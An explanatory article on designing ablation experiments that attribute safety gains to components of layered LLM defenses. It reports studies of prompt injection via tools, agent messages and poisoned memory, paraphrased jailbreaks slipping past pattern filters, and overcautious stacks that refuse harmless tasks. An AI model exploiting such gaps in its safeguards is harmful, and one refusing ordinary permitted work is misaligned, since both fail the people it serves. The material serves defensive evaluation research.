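# Ablation Design for Layered AI Defenses: Attributing Safety Gains to Components

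## Defense stacks and the question of what each component contributes

Applications built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually have several safeguards, which together form a defense stack. Each safeguard that a developer can turn on or off, replace or adjust is called a component, or a layer when the order in which the safeguards run matters. An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters a component to learn what it contributes.

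These stacks mainly defend against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text the model processes, such as a web page or a support ticket, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator.

Developers often test the finished stack and publish one figure for it. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, describes an automated jailbreak that solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off. In an early round of testing against the safeguards, the figure was 10.0%, and after "additional mitigations" it was 0%. This is a good result for the stack, but it does not show which mitigation eliminated the last ten percentage points or whether OpenAI could have done without the others. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations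 in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering researchers, explains that a new method is usually a bundle, and that its headline number does not identify which part produced the gain.

### The path of a request

In a hypothetical customer-service assistant that can search company documents and send email, a user's message first reaches an input filter. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, built one for chatbots that fetch documents before answering (RAG). It combines a list of known attack phrasings with a small classifier that scores how closely each message resembles an attack, so the filter may still catch a rewording that isn't on the list.

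The application then assembles the model's input. This starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, including those about safety. Ahmed and colleagues label every passage by origin (operator, retrieved document or user) and instruct the model to refuse a lower-ranked source that contradicts a higher-ranked one. Only the model's tendency to follow instructions enforces that rule.

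That tendency comes from the model's training, as does its readiness to refuse dangerous requests. Training is therefore a layer too, but it is awkward to experiment on because a company that rents its model from a lab cannot remove the training and has to treat it as fixed.

If the model proposes an action, such as sending an email, checks on tool calls come next. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one check that limits the tools available for a task and another that compares each proposed call with the user's request. The tool's output, which may contain an injection, goes back into the model's working text, so an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) goes through part of the stack again at every step. Finally, an output classifier examines the answer before the user receives it.

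Deployed stacks have more branches than this. In the GPT-5.6 stack, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and forwards what it flags to a slower "safety reasoner", which can block the response. On two of the three models, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer. Accounts that collect enough flags face review, restriction or a ban. The safety reasoner can stop only what reaches it, so a change to the fast classifier changes how much the reasoner appears to contribute, even if the reasoner itself stays the same.

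*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a security gateway for tool calls, warns that an ablation result can be interpreted only alongside a description of the architecture. The paper describes its gateway twice, once from the design documents and once from traces of its behavior, because the two accounts differed. A developer who plans an ablation from the design documents alone may disable a component that never performed the function they assign to it.

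### What developers measure

The main security measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. It is weighed against the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or declines, and against latency and running cost. Ahmed and colleagues report most of these measures. Their three layers cut ASR from 71.4% to 11.3%, blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless queries, and added a median of 61.2 milliseconds of latency, of which the output checks took 29.2.

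ASR alone can be badly misleading. Chen and colleagues ran 66 configurations of 13 published defenses on the same agent tasks. One stack of four defenses blocked every attack but completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. A stack of two defenses let through one attack in 240 and completed 31 of the 40 tasks. Compared with the undefended agent, it completed one fewer task and used 40% fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers bill). The four-defense stack has the better ASR by one attack, but its agent fails at most tasks, which also makes it hard to hijack.

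The plainest reason to measure each component's contribution is to avoid paying for safeguards that add little. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards one at a time on an older open model with weak safety training. A guard model, a separate LLM that classifies prompts and responses, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 74% to 3%. A scheme that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. The other five left it within the margin of error of no defense. A developer who measured only the full stack would not have seen these differences and would have kept paying for all seven. A safeguard with no measurable overall effect can still catch one type of attack. One of the five, a filter for improbable text, caught every prompt with a machine-generated suffix but none of the fluently written attacks.

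Needless refusals are another reason to ask what each component contributes. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Anthropic later rebuilt the biology classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks, where a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. Anthropic knew which component to fix, but Chen and colleagues had a harder case. They traced the 38 harmless tasks that their four-defense stack failed, and only six matched a failure that one defense already produced alone. Thirty arose from the defenses acting together, so for most of these tasks there was no single faulty defense to remove.

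Components also change over time, most often when a new model arrives. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for its newer model on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one layer, but how much safer the whole stack became depends on how many of the newly refused requests the classifiers would have caught anyway, which the refusal rate does not measure.

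### Four configurations and two right answers

A small invented example shows where the difficulty lies. An application has two possible safeguards, a safety prompt and an output classifier. In the language of experimental design each is a factor, something the experimenter varies, and each has two levels, off and on. One choice of level for every factor is a configuration. Two factors with two levels give four configurations, and the developer measures ASR in each:

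| | Classifier off | Classifier on |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety prompt off** | 40% | 10% |
| **Safety prompt on** | 20% | 8% |

We treat these figures as exact for now, though real ones are noisy. Adding the prompt to the bare system lowers ASR from 40% to 20%, a reduction of 20 percentage points. Removing it from the full system raises ASR from 8% to 10%, an increase of 2 points. Both are correct measures of what the prompt contributes, the first in a system without a classifier and the second in a system with one.

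The classifier has two answers as well, 30 points when added alone and 12 when removed from the full stack. Neither pair of answers adds up to the whole gain:

| | Prompt | Classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain when added to the bare system** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Loss when removed from the full system** | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| **Whole gain, from 40% to 8%** | | | 32 |

The standalone gains add up to 18 points more than the full stack's gain, and the removal losses add up to 18 points less. Both gaps equal the interaction, which is the amount by which one component's effect depends on the setting of another. The prompt adds 20 points without the classifier and 2 points with it, a difference of 18. The classifier's effect drops by the same amount, from 30 points without the prompt to 12 with it. The interaction would have a different value on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead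 of differences.

The main effect of a factor is the change in the outcome when that factor is switched, averaged over the settings of the other factors. The prompt's main effect is the average of 20 and 2, or 11 points, and the classifier's is the average of 30 and 12, or 21 points. These averages are useful for ranking components, but they don't describe any system that anyone could deploy, because a deployed system either has the classifier or doesn't.

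The 18 points can be interpreted as overlap between the prompt and the classifier. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed against the bare system. If the prompt alone would stop 20 of those 40, the classifier alone would stop 30, and both together would stop 32, then 18 are attacks that either component would stop on its own. Another 2 are stopped only by the prompt, and 12 only by the classifier. This interpretation assumes that the prompt leaves the classifier's input otherwise unchanged, which cannot be confirmed from the four success rates.

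The same thing happens in published data. Ahmed and colleagues measured every combination of their three layers. The standalone gains were 27.2 points for input screening, 19.6 for the labels and rules in the context, and 32.8 for output auditing, which sum to 79.6. The removal losses, in the same order, were 11.1, 15.4 and 20.2, which sum to 46.7. The whole gain was 60.1, more than the summed removal losses but less than the summed standalone gains. The paper's conclusion that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions is therefore true only if "contribution" means removal loss, yet the paper ranks the layers by standalone gain. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the context layer is the weakest of the three alone, but removing it from the full stack loses more points than removing input screening.

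### Installing, retiring and explaining

Which figure a developer should use depends on the decision at hand.

A team deciding whether to install a component should compare its current system with the same system plus that component. For a team with no defenses, the relevant figures are the 20-point reduction from the prompt alone and the 30-point reduction from the classifier alone, so it would probably start with the classifier. Once the classifier is running, adding the prompt lowers the attack success rate by only 2 points, from 10% to 8%. The prompt may still be worth adding, because a few lines of instructions take little effort to write and stop a fifth of the attacks that still succeed. But the team would also want to know how many harmless requests those lines cause the model to decline.

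To decide whether to retire a component, a team needs its removal loss, measured on the stack now in use. Removal losses are safe to act on only one at a time. Removing the prompt loses 2 points and removing the classifier loses 12, but removing both loses 32. A team that cut both layers based on the separate figures would lose more than twice the 14 points it expected.

A strong component can have a low removal loss if the other components stop most of the same attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an output filter that allowed no leaks, either alone or in a full stack. Without the filter, the remaining defenses leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, or about 0.5%, so removal loss makes the filter look nearly worthless. The other defenses look even less useful by this measure, because removing all of them left the leak rate at zero, but they would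 matter a great deal if someone found a way around the filter.

Explaining the total reduction is a separate task. A safety team may have to account to management or a regulator for the fall from 40% to 8%, which is 32 points, so credits that add up to 50 or 14 points will not work. Dividing the 32 points between the prompt and the classifier requires a rule for splitting the 18 points they share, and the measurements do not determine that rule.

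### Prompts, thresholds and architecture

So far, each factor has been either on or off. Real changes to a stack come in other forms, and the form affects what an experiment can establish.

A prompt change alters the wording of instructions. The possible wordings are unlimited and have no natural order, so a test of one safety prompt measures only that wording. A prompt change also acts through the model, which may become more cautious about everything. Papers sometimes include a prompt change in a larger component. For example, the context layer of Ahmed and colleagues combines the labels and rules with a scanner that removes or flags suspicious documents, so its 19.6 points are the combined effect of all three.

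Changing a detector's threshold changes the score at which it blocks, but not the detector itself. The threshold and the resulting detection and false refusal rates make up the detector's operating point. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the input classifier caught 72.2% of attacks at a false refusal rate of 5.1%, and a stricter threshold would have raised both figures or at least lowered neither. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes the same choice in terms of a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, and says it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer's claim that a classifier is worth 30 points therefore applies to one threshold setting.

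For the biology update to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained it. Anthropic says the new classifier has a shifted boundary and also draws finer distinctions. The 85% fall in fallbacks is the combined effect of these changes. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement doesn't give a rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from finer distinctions and how much from a looser boundary.

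An architectural change adds, removes, reorders or reroutes layers, which alters what other components receive. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this by reordering two defenses without changing their settings. One adds an eight-character marker to untrusted text. The other, a cleaner, deletes anything that looks like a command but skips strings shorter than eight characters. An agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. When marking came first, the marker made the title long enough for the cleaner to process. The cleaner deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote "me". When cleaning came first, the agent copied the title correctly.

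If order counts, the number of possible stacks grows very quickly. Choosing one to four of the 13 defenses, in every order, gives 19,045 stacks, and Chen and colleagues could run only a small sample of them.

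## Removing or adding one component at a time

The two sets of answers in the four-cell example correspond to the two simplest ablation plans. In a removal plan, also called leave-one-out, the experimenter starts from the full stack, switches off one component, measures the result, and switches it back on before moving to the next. In a standalone plan, the experimenter adds each component by itself to the bare system. A third plan, cumulative addition, also starts from the bare system but keeps each component in place as the next is added, ending with the full stack.

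Each plan needs just one more configuration than there are components. For two or three components, a removal plan and a standalone plan together cover every possible combination. For four components they cover 10 of 16, and for seven only 16 of 128. The missing configurations have at least two components on and at least two off.

Cumulative credits always add up to the whole gain, which makes this plan attractive to anyone who has to explain a total. But the credits depend on the order of addition:

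| | Prompt's credit | Classifier's credit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt added first** | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| **Classifier added first** | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The component added first gets credit for its standalone gain and the one added last for its removal loss, so the 18 points of overlap go to whichever came first. With more components, one added in the middle can get less credit than it would in first or last place. In the data of Ahmed and colleagues, output auditing gets 32.8 points if added first and 20.2 if added last, but only 17.5 if added second, right after input screening. Cumulative credits are a fair record of a rollout that happened in that order, but a ranking of components based on them partly reflects the order chosen for the list.

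Papers use different names for these plans, so readers have to check which two configurations a figure compares. Krishnamachari, for example, uses "add-one-in" for cumulative addition, although the phrase could equally describe a standalone test.

### Which plans researchers use

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* surveys 19 layered defenses against prompt injection. Sixteen attribute gains by removing or isolating parts, and the other three make no attribution. Going by the survey's short descriptions, nine of the 16 tested parts on their own. Four added layers cumulatively, including one that also tested parts on their own. Three used removal or an unspecified "component ablation", and one tested every subset of its layers. The survey found the defenses through keyword and database searches and includes its authors' own earlier gateway, so these proportions describe only the sample.

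Still, the most common plan in the sample suits a team with no defenses. A team that already runs a full stack and wants to know which components it can drop will find few published measurements of how much safety is lost when a component is removed.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and found that 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. Only five of the 19 prompt-injection defenses tried a different model in one of their stages. *AblationBench* also found that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations.

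### Four test servers and a rate limit

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, June 2026), a small study, shows how a standalone plan can go wrong. Maiorano built four small servers that imitate LLM applications. One had no defenses. Another had only a refusal filter, which returned a fixed refusal to any message that matched one of eight patterns. A third had only budget controls: a cap on response length, a list of permitted models and a limit of five requests per second from one address. The fourth, the full stack, had both, plus a login requirement for the list of tools and a scrubber that removed credentials and personal data.

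A scanner sent 17 fixed probes to each server and counted findings. A finding is one response that reveals a weakness, and a single probe can produce several because the scanner tries it at several addresses on the server. The probes covered five categories from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a widely used list of security risks:

| Findings | No defense | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
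|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Disclosure of sensitive information** | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Excessive agency (open access to tools)** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **System prompt leakage** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unbounded consumption** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The server with budget controls has no refusal filter, so the totals are not a cumulative series. Compared with the bare server, the filter removes 15 findings and the budget controls remove 34. These sum to 49, but there are only 40 findings, so the two must overlap. In fact, the budget controls remove all 15 findings that the filter removes.

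This is odd, because a limit on length and request rate cannot detect a jailbreak. The rate limit caused the result because the scanner sent all its probes in one session from one address. Once a burst of requests had used up the allowance, the server rejected later ones. The disclosure probes run in a sequence, which the limit cut off before the step at which the server would have leaked its planted credentials. An attacker who paused between requests could still have obtained them. Maiorano warns that an operator who later lifts the limit, perhaps for heavier users, would reopen a disclosure problem that the limit had been hiding.

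The error was visible because Maiorano had recorded the expected result for every cell before the first run. Three cells, all on the budget server, contradicted those expectations: jailbreaks, disclosure and prompt leakage. Without that record, the zeros would have looked like good results.

Removing one component at a time from the same servers could also have misled a team. If someone had removed the refusal filter from the full stack, the rate limit would probably have hidden the jailbreaks again, and the filter would have appeared to contribute nothing. Maiorano did not test that configuration. Counted as four components, the filter, the budget controls, the tool login and the scrubber allow 16 combinations, and the study covers four. No server had only the filter and the budget controls, and the login and the scrubber appeared only in the full stack. The login very likely accounts for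 the six excessive-agency findings, since it is the only control that guards the list of tools. The scrubber's contribution is unknown. Maiorano acknowledges that the design cannot separate interactions from additive effects.

Maiorano ran the scanner ten times on each server, and the counts did not vary between runs. The servers are stubs, simple programs that return fixed responses, and the scanner's one random step (choosing which model name to request) did not affect those responses. Ten runs therefore gave no more information than one. They also provide little evidence about a real model, which samples its words and may refuse a request once and comply the next time. With stubs, it would have been better to use the 40 runs to test other configurations, since 40 runs are enough to test all 16 combinations twice.

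#### Rewording the probes

In a second experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates. The refusal filter blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) but only 5 of 100 paraphrased ones (5%). For prompt leakage, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25%) and none of the 40 paraphrases. Maiorano had told Gemini to avoid the original trigger words, so a filter that looks for set phrases was almost certain to block a smaller share of the paraphrases.

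The filter's 20% block rate before any rewording is more informative than the fall afterward. The same filter had eliminated every jailbreak finding in the 17-probe set, but it blocked far fewer jailbreaks in the larger set because its measured contribution depended heavily on how closely the probes matched its eight patterns.

The budget controls at first appeared to block at least 98% of these attacks. When Maiorano slowed the requests to stay under the rate limit, the controls blocked none of the originals or paraphrases. Maiorano describes budget controls as resistant to paraphrasing, but paraphrasing could not lower a block rate that was already 0% for the originals.

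Maiorano also put Gemini behind the full set of defenses, and the block rates matched those of the filter alone. This doesn't show whether the model's safety training adds protection, because the filter runs first and Gemini never received the messages the filter caught. Maiorano also didn't run Gemini without the filter. The scoring recognized a refusal only by the phrase "cannot help with that", so a refusal in other words would have counted as a successful attack.

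### Warning labels and the most striking case

In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) tested real models, which refused in some runs and complied in others when given identical input. The attacks reached an agent through messages from another agent. Han tested three versions of the attack on three agent programs and five models, running each of the 45 combinations 20 times. One program, Hermes, had a clearly higher refusal rate than the others. Hermes attaches a warning label to messages from other agents, so Han ran ablations to find out whether the label was responsible.

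Han replaced the label with neutral wording, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 60%. Hermes doesn't label its tools or its stored memory, so Han added a label to each. With a malicious tool already installed, attacks succeeded in 95% of runs without a label, and the model refused every attack once the label was added. In the memory test, Han planted the record of an earlier successful attack, which raised the success rate from 0% to 35%. Labeling the memory brought refusals back to 100%. Each of these figures comes from 20 runs.

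These effects are very large for a short piece of text. However, Han ran all three tests on a single pairing of attack and model, chosen because its results "differ most" between Hermes and the other two programs. With that pairing, the model had refused every attack under Hermes, while attacks had succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs under the other two.

Picking the largest of several observed differences exaggerates the effect through chance alone. Suppose a label did nothing, and half of all attacks succeeded with or without it. If an experimenter compared 20 labeled runs with 20 unlabeled runs for each of 15 pairings of attack and model, the largest difference in the label's favor would average about 27 percentage points. Fresh runs on the pairing with that difference would bring it back toward zero. Han collected a fresh baseline for the tool test, but the message and memory tests both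 reused as their baseline the 20 runs whose perfect refusal rate had helped get the pairing selected.

Chance alone does not plausibly explain a rise from 0 of 20 to 12 of 20. The first result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%, and the second with one as low as about 39%. The unusual pairing is a bigger concern. Over all 300 runs per program, the refusal rate was 69% under Hermes and 35% under OpenClaw, one of the other programs, a gap of 34 points. In the selected pairing, the gap was at least 90 points. The ablation therefore shows that a label can decide the outcome, but estimating the usual effect of labels would require testing pairings drawn at random, or all 15.

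### The case for one change at a time

Textbooks on experimental design generally discourage one-at-a-time plans. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003), list the usual reasons. Such plans need more runs than factorial designs for the same precision, they miss some interactions, and they can overlook the best settings. They also make it hard to randomize the order of runs, so drift over time can be mistaken for an effect. Drift is a real risk for a stack built on a rented model, because the provider may update it halfway through the study. Experimenters can still randomize the order of a removal plan, because they know all its configurations in advance.

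For a team that wants to retire a component, though, the removal plan directly measures what the team would lose. The result includes the component's interactions with the others, because they are still running. A layer that receives only what an earlier layer forwards is harder to remove cleanly, because the team must decide what happens to the inputs it would have judged. The plan would also take only 14 configurations for the 13 defenses that Chen and colleagues studied, while testing every on-off combination would take 8,192.

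If a one-at-a-time removal study stops halfway, the comparisons already made also remain valid. This matters because planned experiments may not be finished. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), the engineer Daniel Frey describes asking a maker of farm equipment for its reports on about 30 planned experiments and receiving five, because equipment had broken down or the engineers had found an acceptable answer and moved on.

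#### How large an effect has to be

The statistician Cuthbert Daniel defended one-at-a-time experiments in 1973, on the condition that the effects were large relative to random error. *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems* (Frey, 2008) quotes his view that anyone who has learned much this way must have been studying effects "at least three or four times his average random error per trial".

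In the four-cell example, removing the classifier raises the attack success rate from 8% to 20%. The developer needs roughly 100 to 180 independent attacks per configuration for that 12-point loss to be three or four times the random error of a measured rate. Removing the prompt raises the success rate by only 2 points, so meeting the same standard takes roughly 2,000 to 3,600 attacks per configuration. A study of ordinary size could therefore measure the classifier's removal loss well but provide almost no information about the prompt's.

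#### Adaptive plans

In an adaptive plan, the experimenter measures a starting configuration and then changes one factor at a time, keeping each change if it improves the result and reversing it otherwise. With two levels per factor, this requires measuring one more configuration than there are factors.

Frey and colleagues simulated this plan on 66 outcomes from 27 published experiments in which engineers had tested every combination. They compared it with a fractional factorial design, which tests a balanced subset of the combinations, and gave both plans the same number of runs. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each plan achieved, with the adaptive plan first. Interaction strength is the share of the variation between configurations that comes from interactions, and noise is relative to the size of the factors' effects.

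| Interactions | No noise | Noise half as large as effects | Noise as large as effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild (under 10%)** | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| **Moderate (10–25%)** | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| **Strong (25–50%)** | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| **Dominant (over 50%)** | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

The adaptive plan tended to do better when noise was below about a quarter of the effects, or when interactions made up more than about a quarter of the variation. The fractional design did better when noise was high and interactions were weak.

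Frey and Hungjen Wang explained this result in 2006 with a mathematical model, which Frey summarizes. Each of *n* factors has a main effect drawn at random with standard deviation *m*, each pair of factors has an interaction with standard deviation *w*, and each measurement has an error with standard deviation *e*. The probability that the plan sets the first factor to the level its main effect favors is

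P = 1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin( m / √(m² + (n − 1)w² + e²/2) )

Larger interactions and larger errors both move P closer to 50%. With seven factors and interactions a quarter the size of main effects, P is 82% if the error is a tenth the size of a main effect, 76% if it is the same size and 54% if it is ten times the size.

Interactions reduce P, but the plan also benefits from them. It compares configurations in which the interactions are present, so it tends to keep a change that works well with the settings already chosen. Frey and Wang proved that it benefits from a given interaction more often than chance would. In the lecture, Frey puts the probability at perhaps 60% for an ordinary interaction and up to 80% for the largest one.

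Overall, the adaptive plan reached about 80% of the best possible result. With seven factors, it used 8 of the 128 configurations. When noise was as large as the main effects, the plan outperformed the fractional design once interactions exceeded about a quarter of the main effects, a level Frey considers typical of engineered systems. This condition is looser than Daniel's, but it applies to a different goal. Frey recommends the plan for people who want an improvement and do not need to know exactly where it came from. Its comparisons depend on the settings already chosen, as cumulative credits do. The order of the factors barely affected the quality of the final configuration, but a well-chosen starting point helped a lot.

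The evidence comes from processes such as welding and spray coating, not AI defenses, and covers at most six factors. Strong interactions like those Chen and colleagues found would favor the adaptive plan if the developer runs enough attacks to keep noise low. The developer also has to decide what counts as an improvement. If only the attack success rate counts, the plan could lead to something like Chen and colleagues' four-defense stack, which blocked every attack but failed nearly all the harmless tasks.

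## Replacing a component's verdict instead of removing it

A routed stage is a layer that receives only the inputs an earlier layer forwards to it, like the safety reasoner in the GPT-5.6 stack. Developers use routing to save money. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger, more accurate one. In Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a cheap detector scores inputs, and only those that fall between two thresholds go to a more expensive language model.

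Switching off a routed stage removes its verdicts, the rule that selected its inputs, and the rule for handling inputs it left unresolved. The stage's measured contribution then depends on where the experimenter sends the inputs it would have received.

*ADR* (2026) describes a system that Uber uses to detect attacks on AI agents. A quick triage step closes obviously harmless sessions and forwards the rest to a slower reasoning agent. In a benchmark, the full system detected 28 of 42 attacks, or 67%, with no false alarms. The developers then removed triage and sent every session to the reasoning agent. Detection rose to about 80%, with two false alarms and a 29% higher cost per task. This compares two ways of routing sessions to the same reasoning agent. If the developers had removed triage without rerouting the sessions, the reasoning agent would have received nothing, and detection would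 probably have collapsed. A paper could label either experiment "without triage". Of the 19 layered defenses surveyed in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, ADR is the only one whose description fully states what happens to a deleted stage's inputs.

### Four operations under one name

İpek Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Edip Gümüş, who wrote *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, separate four operations that papers all report as ablation:

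| Operation | What the experimenter does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion** | Switches the stage off | The stage's verdicts, its routing rule and the rule for unresolved inputs, all together |
| **Constant substitution** | Runs the stage as usual but overwrites its verdict with a fixed answer | The verdicts alone |
| **Repair** | Corrects a fault in the stage | Whether the system improves when the stage does |
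| **Transplant** | Puts a different, independently tested component in the stage's place | Whether the system would benefit from a better component |

Replacing a component's verdict with a constant leaves the routing, the thresholds and the later rules in place. If a stage returns either "malicious" or "benign", the experimenter has only two constants to try.

The researchers applied all four operations to BARBICAN, their own group's gateway between a language model and the servers that provide its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Pattern rules and a semantic layer, which compares text with known categories of attack, settle most inputs. Inputs with intermediate scores go to the arbitrator, a small neural classifier. If the arbitrator returns "malicious", the gateway blocks the input. If it returns "benign", the gateway releases the input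 only when a further release rule admits it, so the arbitrator cannot clear a threat on its own. BARBICAN also fails closed, blocking anything still unresolved at the end.

The benchmark has 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. BARBICAN blocked 80.67% of the attacks, with a false refusal rate of 4.16%. The arbitrator received 7,453 inputs, of which 96.82% were attacks, because the earlier layers had already settled most of the harmless prompts. It returned "benign" for 1,342 inputs. The gateway blocked 1,330 of these anyway and released the other 12, all of which were attacks.

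### Three meanings of "off"

In one deletion run, the researchers switched off the arbitrator and marked its inputs as allowed. A later check blocked 6,767 of them again, and the gateway released the other 686. Compared with the normal run, 674 decisions changed, all but one for the worse, and the detection rate fell by 5.4 percentage points to 75.29%. In an ordinary ablation table, that drop would count as the arbitrator's contribution.

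In another run, they left the arbitrator's inputs unresolved. The fail-closed rule then blocked most of them, and only 135 decisions changed. BARBICAN also has a fallback for an unavailable arbitrator, which treats every input as if the verdict had been "malicious". Turning the arbitrator off this way changes 12 decisions, all for the better. The largest of the three figures is 56 times the smallest, for the same stage and the same prompts.

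Fixing the verdict at either constant changed far fewer outcomes than deletion did. With the verdict fixed at "malicious", the gateway blocked the 12 attacks that the arbitrator had released and changed nothing else, so a fixed answer worked slightly better than the classifier. With the verdict fixed at "benign", the gateway released 140 more attacks. These 152 inputs are the only ones whose outcome depends on what the arbitrator returns. At least 522 of the 674 changes in the first deletion run therefore came from the new status that deletion gave to the arbitrator's inputs, not from its verdicts.

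### The bound on a routed stage

The figure of 152 follows from a general bound. An input that never reaches the stage has the same outcome whatever the stage does. An input that reaches the stage is blocked if the verdict is "malicious", or if the verdict is "benign" but the release rule doesn't admit the input. The verdict can therefore change the outcome only for inputs that a "benign" verdict is allowed to release. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* calls these inputs the admissible set, *A*.

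The best possible gain depends on what *A* contains. Suppose the stage always returned "malicious", so that the gateway blocked everything in *A*. A better classifier could improve on this only by releasing harmless inputs, each of which adds one correct decision. Compared with a stage that always returns "benign", a classifier can improve only by blocking attacks in *A*. This gives three limits:

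- Changing the stage's verdicts changes at most |*A*| decisions.
- The gain over a constant "malicious" is at most the number of harmless inputs in *A*.
- The gain over the better of the two constants is at most the number of harmless inputs in *A* or the number of attacks in *A*, whichever is smaller.

Suppose an earlier layer forwards 100 requests to a classifier, of which 90 are attacks and 10 are harmless. A "benign" verdict can release a request only if the request involves no outgoing email. Sixteen of the attacks and 4 of the harmless requests meet that condition.

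| Stage | Harmless requests released | Attacks released | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always "malicious"** | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| **Always "benign"** | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| **Classifier that is right 75% of the time** | 3 | 4 | 89 |
| **Perfect classifier** | 4 | 0 | 94 |
| **Deleted, with all its inputs released** | 10 | 90 | 10 |

A perfect classifier makes only 4 more correct decisions than a constant verdict of "malicious", and the classifier that is right 75% of the time makes one fewer than the constant verdict. Deleting the 75% classifier appears to reduce the number of correct decisions by 79, but most of that drop comes from also removing the policy of blocking requests by default.

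In BARBICAN, 237 harmless inputs reached the arbitrator, but none met the conditions for release, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have made more correct decisions than a constant "malicious" verdict. Finding this out takes only one run beyond the normal one, in which the experimenter fixes the verdict at "benign" and records which inputs are released. A constant "malicious" needs no run because it blocks every input that reaches the arbitrator.

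The bound is exact only if the stage does not affect inputs that bypass it, the release rule uses only the verdict and not, for example, the classifier's confidence, and the handling of one input does not depend on earlier ones. Gateways can break that last condition without their developers noticing. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their earlier gateway, CASCADE, and found that some identical texts received different decisions depending on when they arrived. The thresholds changed after a warm-up period of 50 requests, and all 24 blocks from the threshold rule fell within the first 48 requests. One BARBICAN rule depends on a user's history, but it changed at most one decision in the arbitrator experiments.

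### A better classifier in the same place

Repair and transplant test the bound from the other direction, by improving the stage to see whether the system improves too.

The arbitrator had a bug. Its tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, used a setting meant for a different family of models. The setting put "unknown" markers between words, which lengthened one input from 29 tokens to 51. The arbitrator's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input, was 0.392 on the benchmark, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. After the repair, its AUC was 0.855.

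The gateway as a whole became slightly worse. Its detection rate fell from 80.67% to 80.34%, and its false refusal rate didn't change. The repaired arbitrator returned "benign" for 2,747 inputs, about twice as many as before. It was far better at telling attacks from harmless inputs, but so few of its inputs were harmless that 93.3% of its "benign" verdicts were still wrong. The gateway released 53 inputs because of those verdicts, up from 12, and all 53 were attacks.

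The repaired arbitrator was only decent, so the researchers also tried Prompt Guard 2, Meta's public detector of prompt injections. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.916 on the inputs that reach the arbitrator. It correctly returned "benign" for 202 harmless inputs, but the gateway blocked all of them. In this position, Prompt Guard 2 changed 16 decisions, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, which is too few to rule out chance.

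They then put the same classifier, Prompt Guard 2, in the semantic layer, which helps decide what reaches the arbitrator. It changed 1,015 decisions there, improving 577 and worsening 438. The detection rate rose to 81.31% and the false refusal rate fell to 3.69%. On a separate check set from other collections, the gateway's detection rate rose from 31.2% to 45.4%. The classifier had far more influence here because the semantic layer's scores feed directly into the gateway's decisions.

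Giving a component more influence can also make the defense worse. With Prompt Guard 2 in both positions, the detection rate on the benchmark fell to 75.94%. The new semantic scores satisfied a release condition that no input had met before, and "benign" verdicts released 735 inputs through it. The cap of 152 decisions therefore depends on the earlier layers, and a team that changes one of them has to measure the cap again.

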